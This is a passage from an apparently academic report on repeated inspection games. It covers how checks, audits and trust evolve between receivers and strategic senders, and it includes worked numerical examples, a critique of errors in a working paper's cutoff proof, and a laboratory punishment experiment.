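So far, this report has treated each delivery separately and taken the restaurant's belief about its supplier as given. A restaurant that buys from the same supplier for years learns from its tests, so its belief changes, and its check rate may change too. Suppose that the supplier's type stays the same from one delivery to the next, and that the restaurant decides whether to test each delivery when the oil arrives, without being bound by an earlier announcement.

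### Players who look only at the present

If both sides care only about the current delivery, each delivery repeats the simple game. While the belief λ is below 0.9, the restaurant tests 40 per cent of cases, and the overall cheating rate stays at q* = 0.1.

A supplier of unknown type passes a test with probability 1 − q*, so Bayes' rule gives the belief after a clean test as

λ′ = λ/(1 − q*).

Each clean test raises the belief by one-ninth of its current value. As before, a bad result lowers it to 0, and an untested delivery leaves it unchanged.

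The table follows 100 suppliers, of whom 50 are honest and 50 strategic, so the belief starts at 0.5.

| Clean tests so far | Belief in honesty | Strategic cheating rate on the next delivery | Strategic suppliers not yet caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 23% | 40 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 26% | 31 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 32% | 23 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 42% | 16 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 65% | 9 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 100% | 3 |

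The restaurant stops testing after the sixth clean test, which raises its belief that the supplier is honest above the cutoff. At a check rate of 40 per cent, this takes 15 deliveries on average. Only about 6 per cent of strategic suppliers get that far, but those who do then cheat on every delivery without being caught. The restaurant's belief stays at 0.94 because it gets no new evidence.

The number of clean tests a supplier needs depends on the starting belief that it is honest and on the cost of a test. A supplier who starts at 0.8 needs two, and one who starts at 0.1 needs 21. If a test cost 5 instead of 10, the cutoff would be 0.95, and each clean test would be weaker evidence because only one case in twenty would be bad. A supplier who starts at 0.5 would then need 13 clean tests, and fewer than 3 per cent of strategic suppliers would pass them all.

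A restaurant that thought ahead would keep testing after the probability that the supplier is honest reached 0.94. Suppose it expects ten more deliveries after this one. If the supplier is strategic, a test saves 100 today and lowers the loss on each later delivery from 100 to the 10 that a known strategic supplier costs, which saves another 900. The chance that the supplier is strategic is 5.9 per cent, so one more test is worth about 59 and costs 10. But a strategic supplier who expected the test would send good oil that day, and the test would reveal nothing.

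### Why a strategic sender may be honest for now

Suppliers can think ahead too. Suppose a strategic supplier has passed five tests and values each delivery at 90 per cent of the one before. After one more clean test, it will be trusted and will gain 40 on every later delivery. Those gains are worth 0.9 × 40/(1 − 0.9) = 360 today.

At a check rate of 40 per cent, cheating and honesty bring the same average payoff today. If the restaurant doesn't test, the supplier is in the same position tomorrow whichever oil it sent. If the restaurant does test, good oil brings the supplier the 360 in later payoffs and cheap oil brings nothing. Honesty is worth 0.4 × 360 = 144 more than cheating, so every strategic supplier would send good oil at this point.

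It cannot be an equilibrium for every strategic supplier to send good oil either. A clean test would no longer separate the two types, so the belief would stay at 0.85 and the supplier would never earn the trust that rewards honesty. When both sides look ahead, strategic suppliers have to cheat often enough for a clean test to be informative, and the trust that follows has to be worth just enough to make some of them send good oil.

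### Grants that depend on reputation

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, find such a balance for an administrator who pays advances to an agency, one project at a time. Staff at the United Nations Development Programme, for example, consider audit findings before deciding on further advances. The agency is either committed (the honest type) or strategic. A strategic agency can carry out the project, which brings it nothing, or keep the advance.

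In each period the administrator can withhold funding, fund without audits, or fund under an audit programme. The programme has an expected cost of c per period and inspects the project with probability τ (tau). An inspection always reveals what happened. Before it acts, the agency learns whether the programme is in place, but not whether an inspection will follow. An agency that diverts the money pays no fine and keeps what it took, so it can lose only its future funding. The administrator cannot make binding promises about later periods.

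A completed project is worth b to the administrator, and funding a project costs k. Both sides value the next period at a fraction β of the present one. With b = 3, k = 1, c = 0.3, β = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the equilibrium has two cutoffs, at beliefs of 0.11 and 0.90.

| Belief that the agency is committed | What the administrator does | What a strategic agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.11 | Gives no funding | Has nothing to divert |
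| Between 0.11 and 0.90 | Funds, always with the audit programme | Usually diverts, sometimes carries out the project |
| Exactly 0.90 | Funds, and uses the programme 78 per cent of the time, by lottery | Carries out the project under the programme, diverts without it |
| Above 0.90 | Funds without audits | Always diverts |

The upper cutoff is 1 − c/b. At or above that belief, a strategic agency carries out every project under the programme to protect its reputation. The programme therefore gains b whenever the agency is strategic, an average gain of 3 × (1 − λ), which equals its cost of 0.3 when λ is 0.9. The restaurant that could announce its check rate had a cutoff of the same form, at 0.96, because there too the sender knew about the checks before acting. Here, though, the administrator is bound for only one period at a time.

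The lower cutoff is the belief at which the administrator breaks even on funding with audits. A relationship with an agency at the upper cutoff is worth (3 − 1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.9) = 17 to the administrator. A completed project brings 3 now plus a chance of reaching that relationship through a clean inspection. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 17 = 7.65, for a total of 10.65. Below the upper cutoff, the agency completes the project with probability λ/0.9. Funding with audits costs 1.3, so the administrator breaks even when 10.65 × λ/0.9 = 1.3, or at a belief of about 0.11. Without audits, the administrator would fund an agency only if it held a belief in the agency's honesty above k/b, or one third.

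### What one clean inspection does

An agency that starts at 0.5 stays under the programme until its first inspection, which comes after two periods on average, and the belief does not change before then. During this time a strategic agency carries out only 11 per cent of its projects, so 55.6 per cent of all projects are completed. If the inspection finds a completed project, the belief rises to 0.5/0.556 = 0.9. If it finds a diversion, the belief falls to 0 and funding ends. One clean inspection has the same effect as six clean tests did when the players were short-sighted, because far more strategic agencies fail it.

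The jump after a clean inspection has to end exactly at the upper cutoff. A strategic agency that carries out a project gives up one advance today for a 50 per cent chance of being inspected and found clean. It values next period's prospects at 90 per cent of what they would be worth today, so it is indifferent only if the prospect after a clean inspection is worth 1/(0.9 × 0.5) = 2.22 advances. If the jump ended just below the cutoff, the agency could expect only 1.82 advances before an inspection caught it, so it would rather divert today's advance. If the jump ended above the cutoff, the agency could keep every advance for ever, which is worth 10. All strategic agencies would then behave, and the administrator would learn nothing from a clean inspection.

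The lottery at the cutoff gives the agency the right amount. The administrator skips the programme in 22 per cent of periods, and the agency keeps those advances. A stream of 0.22 advances per period is worth 0.22/0.1 = 2.22. The administrator doesn't mind running this lottery, because at 0.9 the programme is worth exactly what it costs.

From then on, inspections occur in 39 per cent of periods and every one is clean. Both types complete the projects under the programme, so the findings no longer change the belief about which type the agency is. A strategic agency can have a hundred clean findings in a row and still divert 22 per cent of its advances. The inspections remain necessary because a strategic agency would stop carrying out projects without them.

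As in the restaurant's game, more trust does not always lead to less bad behaviour. Nearly every project is completed just below the upper cutoff, but one in ten disappears just above it. The administrator accepts this because it no longer pays for audits.

### Why cheaper audits leave fewer strategic agencies with funding

Suppose the cost of the programme halves to 0.15. The table compares the two equilibria for agencies that start at a belief of 0.5.

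| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| Upper cutoff | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Strategic agencies that keep their funding | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Agencies still funded in the long run, of 100 | 55.6 | 52.6 |
| Projects completed per period, of 100 agencies | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Share of funded projects completed | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Value of an agency to the administrator | 8.39 | 8.75 |

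A cheaper programme is worth running at higher levels of trust, so the upper cutoff rises to 0.95. A clean inspection now has to raise the belief that an agency is committed from 0.5 to 0.95. Committed agencies always pass, so a clean result can become stronger evidence only if strategic agencies pass less often. If strategic agencies still completed 11 per cent of their projects, a clean inspection would raise the belief only to 0.9. They would then still be under constant audits, and the gain from passing would no longer make up for the advance they gave up. So they divert more often, until a clean inspection raises the belief to 0.95.

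The administrator gains even though agencies complete fewer projects in total, because it pays less for audits and funds fewer agencies that will divert part of the money. The reform would look like a failure if judged only by the number of completed projects. This comparison applies to agencies that are under audit at both prices. Cheaper audits also open funding to agencies with beliefs between 0.096 and 0.110, which got nothing before.

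If the programme detected more diversion at the same cost, by inspecting 80 per cent of projects instead of 50, the upper cutoff would stay at 0.9 and the same 11 per cent of strategic agencies would keep their funding. The first inspection would come sooner. The administrator would need to leave out the programme in only 14 per cent of periods, so the remaining strategic agencies would divert less.

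But more inspections usually cost more. Suppose each one costs 0.6, which gives the original cost of 0.3 at τ = 0.5. Inspecting slightly more often then helps the administrator when its belief about an agency is below about 0.56 and hurts it when the belief is above that. Near the upper cutoff, the administrator has little left to learn, so the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov prove that this equilibrium exists, but they do not prove that it is the only one. Cheaper audits might have a different effect in another equilibrium of the same game. Theirs also depends on several details of the set-up:

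- Inspections never accuse an agency falsely. At the upper cutoff, every agency under the programme completes its project, so any bad finding would have to be an error. The administrator would ignore it, and diversion would cost the agency nothing. Kirstein's enforcer ignored positive drug tests for the same reason.
- The administrator cannot choose a lighter programme. If it could, the agency's response to that option would no longer fit the values that hold the equilibrium together.
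- The agency knows whether the programme is in place. If the administrator hid its choice, the agency could not behave under audit and divert otherwise.

An inspection that is sometimes inconclusive does no such damage if it is inconclusive equally often for both types. It then acts like a lower τ.

### When the partner's quality can change

A fixed type is a strong assumption, because a press that makes good oil this year may let its equipment run down, and one that made bad oil may replace its staff. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, study a partner whose quality can change. Quality is either good or bad and stays the same until an occasional shock resets it. The harder the partner is working when the shock arrives, the more likely the new quality is to be good. Trust is the receiver's belief that quality is currently good.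 At every moment, the receiver decides whether to keep the deal going and whether to pay for an inspection, which reveals the current quality. It cannot commit to later decisions, and there are no fines.

In the equilibria with the most interesting behaviour, trust falls into three regions. The highest is *blind trust*, where the receiver deals without inspecting. The lowest is *blind distrust*, where it neither deals nor inspects. The middle region is *oversight*.

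A clean inspection raises trust to 1. The receiver would learn nothing from inspecting again right away, so it pauses inspections. The partner knows this and stops making an effort, and trust gradually falls as the last result gets older. When trust reaches the oversight region, the receiver starts inspecting at random, at a constant rate, while it continues to deal with the partner. The partner now makes some effort, and more as trust falls further.

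Suppose a press's quality resets once a year on average. Good oil earns the restaurant 50 a year and bad oil costs it 100 a year, so it wants to buy only if the chance of good oil is above two thirds. An inspection costs 1, and the restaurant discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. If a failed inspection ends the relationship, the pause in inspections lasts about 51 days, during which trust falls from 1 to 0.87. Random inspections then begin. Trust keeps falling towards 0.68 but stays above it, and so above two thirds, which means the restaurant keeps buying until an inspection fails.

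After a failed inspection, trust is 0 and the relationship either breaks down or recovers. In a breakdown, the partner makes no effort and the receiver never inspects again, which ends the relationship. In a recovery, the partner works as hard as it can, and the receiver inspects again after a fixed time to see whether quality has improved. If it has, trust goes back to 1 and the cycle restarts.

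The timing of inspections depends on the level of trust because the players' interests change with it. When trust is high, the receiver wants to inspect a partner who has been slacking, and the partner wants to slack if no inspection is near. The partner would exploit any predictable date, so inspections are random, as in the simple game. When trust is low, the receiver wants to inspect only if the partner has probably improved, and the partner wants to improve only if an inspection is coming. Both gain from a known date, but only if each expects the other to act as planned. If neither does, the relationship breaks down, as with the restaurant and supplier who refused to deal because each expected the worst.

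Messages can solve this problem if the partner can see its own quality. The partner can then report an improvement, and the receiver inspects at once. As with the supplier's claims about its batches, some reports must be false for checks to be worthwhile. Achim and Knoepfle show that inspecting after a report gives the receiver a higher payoff than waiting for a fixed date. Messages do not help while trust is high, because the partner would say whatever kept the receiver from inspecting.

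Achim and Knoepfle give real examples that resemble these patterns. The American workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site. In Pakistan and Kenya, foreign aid has gone through cycles in which corruption rose, donors froze their funds, the government made reforms and the aid returned. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because other causes would produce the same patterns.

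### How cheap oversight can destroy effort

In the press example, suppose the cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.25. The restaurant then inspects sooner, and the pause shrinks from about 51 days to 26. The press gains most during the pause, when it sells its oil without making an effort. Shorter pauses therefore make the relationship less valuable to the press, which reduces the reward for passing an inspection. If the contract was only just valuable enough to induce effort, the press now makes none, and the equilibrium with effort disappears.

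When grant audits became cheaper, fewer strategic agencies reached the upper cutoff, but those that did were as willing to behave as before, and the administrator still gained. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, by contrast, cheaper inspections may lead the partner to give up effort entirely, and the receiver can end up worse off. More inspections also make the partner work harder at a given level of trust, as they usually do, so cheaper inspections do harm only when the partner's stake in the relationship is small.

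A receiver who could commit to an inspection policy would avoid the problem. Achim and Knoepfle note that it would either inspect at a fixed rate, with the partner always working, or never inspect and never deal. The fixed rate would sometimes require it to inspect a partner whose quality it already knew. Without commitment, a receiver will not make a costly inspection when it would learn nothing, so inspections pause after a clean result.

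### Random dates or a timetable

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best inspection schedule for a regulator who can commit to one in advance. The firm's quality changes with its effort and with chance. The regulator publishes what it finds, and the firm earns more when customers think its quality is high. The best schedule is the cheapest one that keeps the firm making an effort at all times.

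The firm works if the next inspection is near enough. Varas and colleagues measure nearness by discounting from the inspection date to the present, at the interest rate plus the rate at which shocks reset quality. An inspection today counts as 1, and one in the distant future as almost 0. In the press example, the combined rate is 1.1 a year. Suppose the press works as long as the average nearness is at least 0.5.

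If the regulator inspects on fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep the nearness at least 0.5 even then, the dates can be no more than 7.6 months apart, or about 1.6 inspections a year. If inspections come at random at a constant rate, the nearness never changes, and 1.1 inspections a year are enough. Fixed dates waste money because the press has more incentive to work than it needs as each date approaches.

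If the regulator also wants the information for its own sake, for instance to steer pupils towards good schools, some random inspections will come too soon after the last one to reveal much. The best policy may then combine random and scheduled inspections. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a set time after an inspection, then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random. For the press, a pause of four months requires inspecting 44 per cent of firms as soon as it ends and the rest at a constant rate of 1.1 a year. When information matters most, the regulator inspects every firm on a fixed date.

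Varas and colleagues think this explains why inspectors visit restaurant kitchens without warning, while airlines check their aircraft after a set number of flying hours. A restaurant can easily clean its kitchen for an inspection it knows is coming, whereas with aircraft, finding a fault in time matters more than surprising the operator.

Their policy and Achim and Knoepfle's equilibrium can both contain a pause followed by random inspections, but the firm's behaviour during the pause shows whether the inspector has committed. With commitment, the firm works throughout the pause because it knows that an inspection is likely when the pause ends, whereas without commitment it does nothing until the pause is over.

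### Paying to see the past record

Many receivers deal with a sender only once, so they cannot build up a belief from their own checks, but they may be able to look at what happened to others. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) models customers who arrive one after another and pay to see a firm's past behaviour, with longer records costing more. The firm is either good or opportunistic, and only the firm knows which.

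The opportunistic firm behaves well until its last offence is further back than any customer checks. It then exploits the customers who trust it most, and the cycle starts again. For example, if no customer looked back further than five deliveries, a supplier could hide a bad one by sending five good ones after it.

Liu's earlier version, *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2006), adds that customers choose at random how much of the record to buy, but don't randomise once they have read it. The random check is now on the oil's history instead of the oil itself. Liu finds that every equilibrium has these cycles in a wide class of such games. Achim and Knoepfle point out that the model is limited because every customer faces the same problem and randomises in the same way, so the amount of checking has no pattern over time. Checking can pause or follow a timetable only if the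 same receiver stays in the relationship.

### When only detected lies enter the record

A record can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study an online seller of refurbished phones with a public honesty score. Admitting that a phone is poor always counts in the seller's favour, but describing a poor phone as excellent counts against the seller only if somebody detects the lie.

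Suppose the seller lies about a share u of its poor phones, and γ (gamma) is the chance that somebody detects a lie. The score settles at

(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

If the seller lies about half its poor phones and 40 per cent of those lies are discovered, then for every 100 poor phones the record contains 50 admissions and 20 lies. The score is 50/70, or 71 per cent, even though the seller tells the truth about only half its poor phones. The score is correct only if every lie is discovered, or if the seller always lies or never does.

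A buyer who knows γ can correct for this. With a score of r, the true lying rate is (1 − r)/(1 − (1 − γ)r), which is one half in the example. The seller gains nothing by managing its score against buyers who make this correction. Its best policy is to be always honest or always dishonest, depending on how much buyers mind getting a bad phone compared with missing a good one.

The seller earns more from buyers who take its score at face value. Suppose 30 per cent of phones are good, 30 per cent of lies are detected, and buyers lose as much from a bad phone as they gain from a good one. The seller does best by lying about half of its bad phones, which keeps its score at 77 per cent. It then makes a sale in 42 per cent of periods, compared with 30 per cent if buyers corrected the score. Arcaklioglu and Eksin do not explain why buyers would fail to correct it, and they do not claim that this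 behaviour is an equilibrium.

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller gains nothing by building up a score and then spending it if the score adjusts slowly. It loses the gain when it rebuilds the score, so it does as well to hold one level. Liu's result differs because the customers in that model reason correctly from a short record, and the firm can wait until an offence drops off it. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a lie fades from the average gradually. Their simulations show that the seller does profit from cycles if demand is seasonal, because it can save its credibility for the busy months.

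The restaurant could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose a supplier cheats on half its deliveries and the restaurant tests 40 per cent of them. Of 100 deliveries, 50 are bad and the tests catch 20, so 80 have no complaint against them. A manager who counted those 80 as good would estimate that the supplier is honest 80 per cent of the time. Only the 40 tested deliveries are evidence, and 20 of them were good, which gives an estimate of 50 per cent.

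## Testing a proof that checks fall as trust rises

In a single dealing, the net gain from checking falls as the receiver's trust rises, so the receiver checks only when trust is below a cutoff. In a repeated relationship, a check also changes the value of future dealings, and that effect need not fall with trust. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov 2025), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, tries to prove that a single cutoff still exists in the repeated game. Two steps of the proof conflict with the game the paper describes, but paying the receiver for detected cheating restores part of the result.

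The equations discussed below are the same in the first version (September 2025) and the October 2025 working paper. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2026) uses a different model of the same kind of relationship, and its equations contain neither error.

### The game and its two reputations

In every period, a sender secretly chooses whether to be honest or deceive, and a receiver openly chooses whether to check. A check always reveals the truth. The amount B is both the value of an honest period to the receiver and the sender's gain from deceiving. Both sides value the next period at a fraction δ (delta) of the present one, like β in the grants example. The numbers below use B = 100, C = 10 and δ = 0.9.

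A caught sender keeps its gain, and the receiver recovers nothing and gets no compensation, so R, K and D are all zero. Detection matters only because it ends the relationship, after which both sides get nothing. In the restaurant example, the restaurant would still have to pay for the cheap oil after discovering it, and could only refuse to deal with that supplier again.

Each side may have a type that never changes its behaviour. The sender may be honest by nature, with probability λ. The receiver may be *vigilant* by nature, which means that it checks in every period. The sender's belief that it faces the vigilant type is μ (mu). If a strategic receiver checks with probability ρ, the total check rate is

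p = μ + (1 − μ)ρ.

A check raises the receiver's reputation for vigilance from μ to μ/p, where p is the total check rate. If μ is 0.1 and p is 40 per cent, one check raises μ to 0.25. Skipping a check lowers it to 0 for good, because the vigilant type never skips. Özdoğan and Barlo (2021), in *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation*, found that a reputation for vigilance lets a patient regulator facing short-sighted agents prevent bad behaviour in the long run at no cost.

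Lukyanov claims that the receiver checks only when λ is below a cutoff and the sender deceives only when μ is below another. Checks would then become rarer as the sender builds a record of honesty. In a simplified case, the sender would be indifferent between honesty and deception at a total check rate of (1 − δ)/δ, which is 11 per cent when δ is 0.9.

### The sender's condition

Let S₊ be what the future is worth to a strategic sender after a clean check, and S₀ what it is worth after a period without a check. The sender's two options are worth

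- deception: B + δ(1 − p)S₀
- honesty: δpS₊ + δ(1 − p)S₀

The last term is the same in both, because nobody learns what the sender did in a period without a check. It cancels, and the sender is indifferent when

B = δpS₊.

This follows directly from the paper's equation 4.1, which gives the sender's payoffs. But equation 5.1, the indifference condition Lukyanov uses from then on, is B = δp(S₊ − S₀).

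Equation 5.1 would be right for a game in which a caught sender carries on as if nobody had checked. The paper's own extension shows this by having detection lead to a fixed number of periods with compulsory checks instead of ending the relationship. If that number is zero, the sender's condition is equation 5.1, and as the punishment gets longer, the condition approaches B = δpS₊. An online appendix, in which Lukyanov allows some clean checks to stay private, also arrives at the version without the subtraction when all of them are public.

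To get the formula (1 − δ)/δ, Lukyanov sets S₊ − S₀ equal to B/(1 − δ), the value of gaining B in every period forever. The same simplified case assumes that S₀ also equals B/(1 − δ). With the numbers above, S₊ would have to be 2,000, but no sender can earn more than 1,000.

The corrected condition gives p = B/(δS₊). Since S₊ cannot exceed B/(1 − δ), the formula (1 − δ)/δ is a lower bound on the check rate. The check rate equals this bound only if one clean check frees the sender from all later checks. If the sender instead expects a check in one of every five later periods, its future is worth at most 100/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 357, and the check rate has to be at least 31 per cent, almost three times the lower bound.

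A check rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so δ must also be at least ½. If δ is 0.4, the formula gives a check rate of 150 per cent. A sender that keeps its gain when caught and cares that little about the future will deceive even if it is certain to be checked.

The corrected condition also shows that, without a fine, the sender gains from honesty only if a clean check leads to lighter checking later. If the check rate stayed at p for ever, honesty today would only postpone the deception. Deceiving at once would be better by B(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp), which is about 22 at a check rate of 40 per cent. Lukyanov derives the same expression in the online appendix for a game in which nobody sees the checks.

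### The receiver's condition

Write W₊ and W₀ for what the future is worth to the receiver after a clean check and after no check. Today's deal brings the receiver the same whether it checks or not, apart from the cost, and a check that finds deception ends everything. The net gain from checking is therefore

δ[(1 − q)W₊ − W₀] − C,

where q = (1 − λ)σ is the overall cheating rate, as before. Lukyanov's equation 5.2 sets this expression to zero, which is correct.

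Proposition 4.2 then has a sign error. Lukyanov defines cost minus benefit as C − δ[(1 − q)W₊ − W₀] and argues that it falls as λ rises. That would make checking more attractive as trust rises, but Lukyanov concludes the opposite. The argument for the fall is also incomplete, because it relies on (1 − q)W₊ rising with λ and leaves out W₀, which rises too.

In the simplest example, the calculated sign is right but the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a strategic sender deceives half the time whatever the receiver does. Dealing with a sender known to be strategic is then worth 50 a period, or 500 in all. At λ = 0, a check finds deception half the time and so loses a future worth 0.9 × 500 = 450. Its net gain is −10 − 0.5 × 450 = −235. At λ = 0.5 the net gain is −122.5, and at λ = 1 it is −10. The gain rises with trust but is never positive, so the receiver never checks.

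Lukyanov also gives a formula for the receiver's cutoff in the simplified case, in which a clean check makes strategic senders deceive less in the next period. If their cheating rate drops by g, the formula reduces to

λ* = 1 − C/[(1 − δ)Bg].

With the numbers above, the cutoff is 1 − 1/g. Since g cannot exceed 1, the cutoff is never above zero, even if a clean check stopped all deception in the next period. According to the text beside the formula, the cutoff rises with C/B, but in the formula it falls.

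### Why checks have little value at both ends

At λ = 1, a check finds nothing and costs the receiver C. At λ = 0, a clean result leaves the belief at 0, and a bad result brings no money and ends the relationship. If the sender also knows that the receiver is not vigilant, the receiver again loses at least C by checking. Because the gain from checking is negative at both ends, it cannot change sign exactly once, so the receiver either never checks or checks only at some beliefs in between.

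In this game, even the range in between disappears once the receiver has skipped a check. Any series of checks must have a last one, because each check has to add at least its cost to a relationship that can never be worth more than 1,000. After the last check, a strategic sender deceives in every period, so the relationship is worth 1,000 times the belief in honesty. A clean result raises that belief from λ to λ/(1 − q) but happens only with probability 1 − q, so the future after the check is worth 1,000λ on average. The receiver could get that much without checking and save the 10 that the check costs, so the last check is not worth making. The same reasoning then rules out the check before it, and so on back to the first. This argument covers every equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the two beliefs.

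Before the first skipped check, a reputation for vigilance can make checks worthwhile, because a strategic sender may stay honest while it thinks the receiver might always check. The future after a clean check is worth at most 1,000, and after a skipped one at least 1,000λ. The net gain from a check is therefore at most

900(1 − λ)(1 − σ) − 10.

Checks must stop once trust is above about 0.99, so the claim holds when trust is high. When trust is low, whether it holds depends on σ. If a strategic sender always deceives, the limit is −10 at every belief.

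Lukyanov's appendix proof of the cutoff uses a different formula for the gain from checking. The formula includes a payment for detected deception that is missing from the receiver's payoffs in equation 4.2, and it allows the relationship to continue after a cheat is caught. The proof then relies on a clean check raising belief by less as λ increases, which is true only at higher beliefs. If strategic senders deceive half the time, the rise in belief is as follows.

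| Belief in honesty λ | Belief after a clean check | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A receiver who is certain that the sender is honest, or certain that the sender is not, learns nothing from a clean result. Suppose each extra 0.01 of belief is worth 1 to the receiver. Without the payment, the appendix formula then implies that a check costing 10 is worthwhile only at beliefs between 0.13 and 0.77, so there are two cutoffs.

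### How compensation restores a single cutoff

Now let the receiver get compensation K when a check finds deception. The net gain becomes

(1 − λ)σK − C + h(λ), where h(λ) = δ[(1 − q)W₊ − W₀].

The new term is σK at zero trust and falls at a constant rate to zero at full trust, so it is largest where checks had no value before. If σ stays fixed and σK is greater than the steepest upward slope of h, the total falls as trust rises, whatever the current belief. There is then one cutoff, provided that the gain is positive at zero trust (σK + h(0) > C).

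The function h can be worked out for a strategic sender who always deceives at the same rate σ. By catching such a sender, the receiver gives up a future worth

Z = δ(1 − σ)B/(1 − δ).

The other parts of h cancel, leaving h(λ) = −(1 − λ)σZ, and the net gain is

(1 − λ)σ(K − Z) − C.

This is the formula for a single dealing, with the value of detection D equal to K − Z. Losing the relationship acts as a negative recovery. The gain falls with trust if K is greater than Z, and the cutoff is

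λ* = 1 − C/[σ(K − Z)],

which is above zero if K exceeds Z + C/σ. The receiver need only look one check ahead, because a clean result always raises the belief and so can never make a later check worthwhile when the present one is not.

| Strategic cheating rate σ | Future given up by catching a cheat, Z | Smallest K that makes any check worthwhile | Cutoff if K = 200 | Cutoff if K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
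| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 101 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 193 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 470 | None: never check | 0.60 |

If the sender always deceives, any compensation above the cost of the check is enough to make checking worthwhile. A sender who is often honest is worth keeping, so the compensation must also make up for losing the relationship. Lukyanov reaches a condition of the same form for a continuous-time version in the online appendix, C = (1 − λ)σ(K − W), where W is the value of the relationship to the receiver.

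Compensation can also help on the sender's side if the sender pays it. The sender's condition becomes B = p(K + δS₊), so if K is at least B, the check rate no longer exceeds 1 when δ is small. In the example with a check in one later period out of five, a payment of 100 lowers the required check rate from 31 to 28 per cent.

The repaired result still assumes that the cheating rate does not respond to trust. In the simple game, strategic senders cheat more as trust rises, so the term (1 − λ)σK stays constant up to the cutoff. A single crossing at a fixed σ describes the receiver's best reply to one given cheating rate, not how the check rate moves in equilibrium. Lukyanov's continuous-time result assumes instead that strategic senders deceive no more often when the receiver trusts them more, which is false in the simple game.

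The proof also assumes that detection always ends the relationship. With σ = 0.5, a receiver who has just caught the sender would rather continue, because the future is worth 450 to it today. If the receiver could continue, the sender would lose its only reason to be honest.

### What the 2026 model changes

In the later paper, a firm decides whether to break a rule and an inspector tries to audit it. The firm may be committed to compliance, with probability λ. The inspector may be *constrained*, meaning that it rarely manages an audit, or it may be able to choose how hard to try. A detected violation costs the firm a fine F on top of its future, and an audit detects a violation with probability d. In the notation used here, the firm's gain from violating is

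G − pd(G + F) − δpdS₊.

Only the future payoff after a clean audit appears here. Lukyanov explains that the future payoff after no audit cancels, as in the corrected condition above. Detection now gives the inspector a reward and prevents that day's loss, so an audit has value even when the firm is certain to be strategic. Ending the relationship also spares the inspector later losses. Lukyanov points out that current payoffs alone do not determine whether the effects on the future are positive or negative.

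The paper proves a single cutoff only for an auxiliary problem in which strategic firms violate in every period, so σ is fixed at 1. In the numerical example with δ = 0.9, the inspector should try hard as long as the firm is less than 92 per cent likely to be committed.

To apply this to the full game, Lukyanov looks at long runs without an audit. Each missed audit makes it more likely that the inspector is constrained but gives no information about the firm. After enough of them, every strategic firm violates, even though an unconstrained inspector is trying as hard as it can. This inspector gradually loses its reputation for being able to audit, whereas the 2025 receiver loses its reputation for vigilance in one step. The guarantee is weak in practice. In the example, which starts from even odds that the inspector is constrained, the proof needs 575 missed audits in a row and shows only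 that the chance of such a run is at least about 4.5 in a million. Firms may start to violate much sooner, but the proof does not establish when.

### Four tests for a proof of this kind

The first two tests adapt the steps for a single dealing to a relationship that continues.

1. Check the signs. Differentiate every term that contains λ, including the value of not checking, and note whether the result is the slope of benefit minus cost or of cost minus benefit.
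2. Check the endpoints. Work out from the payoffs what a check would bring at λ = 0 and λ = 1, counting its effect on the rest of the relationship. The gain at 0 may be negative even when a check costs little.
3. Check that the values are feasible. Put numbers into each formula, including a low δ and a high one. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and no future can be worth more than the best possible payoff in every period.
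4. Check whether σ is held fixed. If the derivative treats the cheating rate as constant but the sender can change it, repeat the calculation with the equilibrium value of q = (1 − λ)σ at each belief.

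## Comparing the model with what people do

In the game without commitment, the model makes three predictions about behaviour, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. The check rate depends on the sender's payoffs. It equals G/(G + F), so a larger penalty should lower it, while a cheaper or better-paid check should leave it unchanged. If inspectors check more often when only their own reward rises, the prediction fails.
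2. Cheating depends on the receiver's payoffs. Its overall rate is C/D, which does not contain the sender's penalty. If cheating falls when only that penalty rises, the penalty paradox fails.
3. Checks stop when belief in honesty passes 1 − C/D. A gradual decline would not disprove this, because receivers' costs may differ. Better evidence against it would be receivers who keep checking trusted partners at a loss. A restaurant that ran 1,000 tests on trusted suppliers and found 20 bad cases would have spent 10,000 to save 2,000.

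### Harsher punishment in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the first two predictions in an experiment where 196 people could steal real money or try to catch those who did. Rauhut and Junker (2009) describe the design in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a knowledge quiz. A computer then made half of them inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half inspectors. They played 30 periods, each time in new random groups of two inspectees and two inspectors.

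A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft, so the predicted theft rate, C/D, was one half under either punishment. A caught thief kept the 5 points but paid a fine of 6 under low punishment and 25 under high punishment, so G was 5 and F, the net loss, was 1 or 20. The predicted inspection rate was therefore 5/6, or 83 per cent, under low punishment and 5/25, or 20 per cent, under high punishment.

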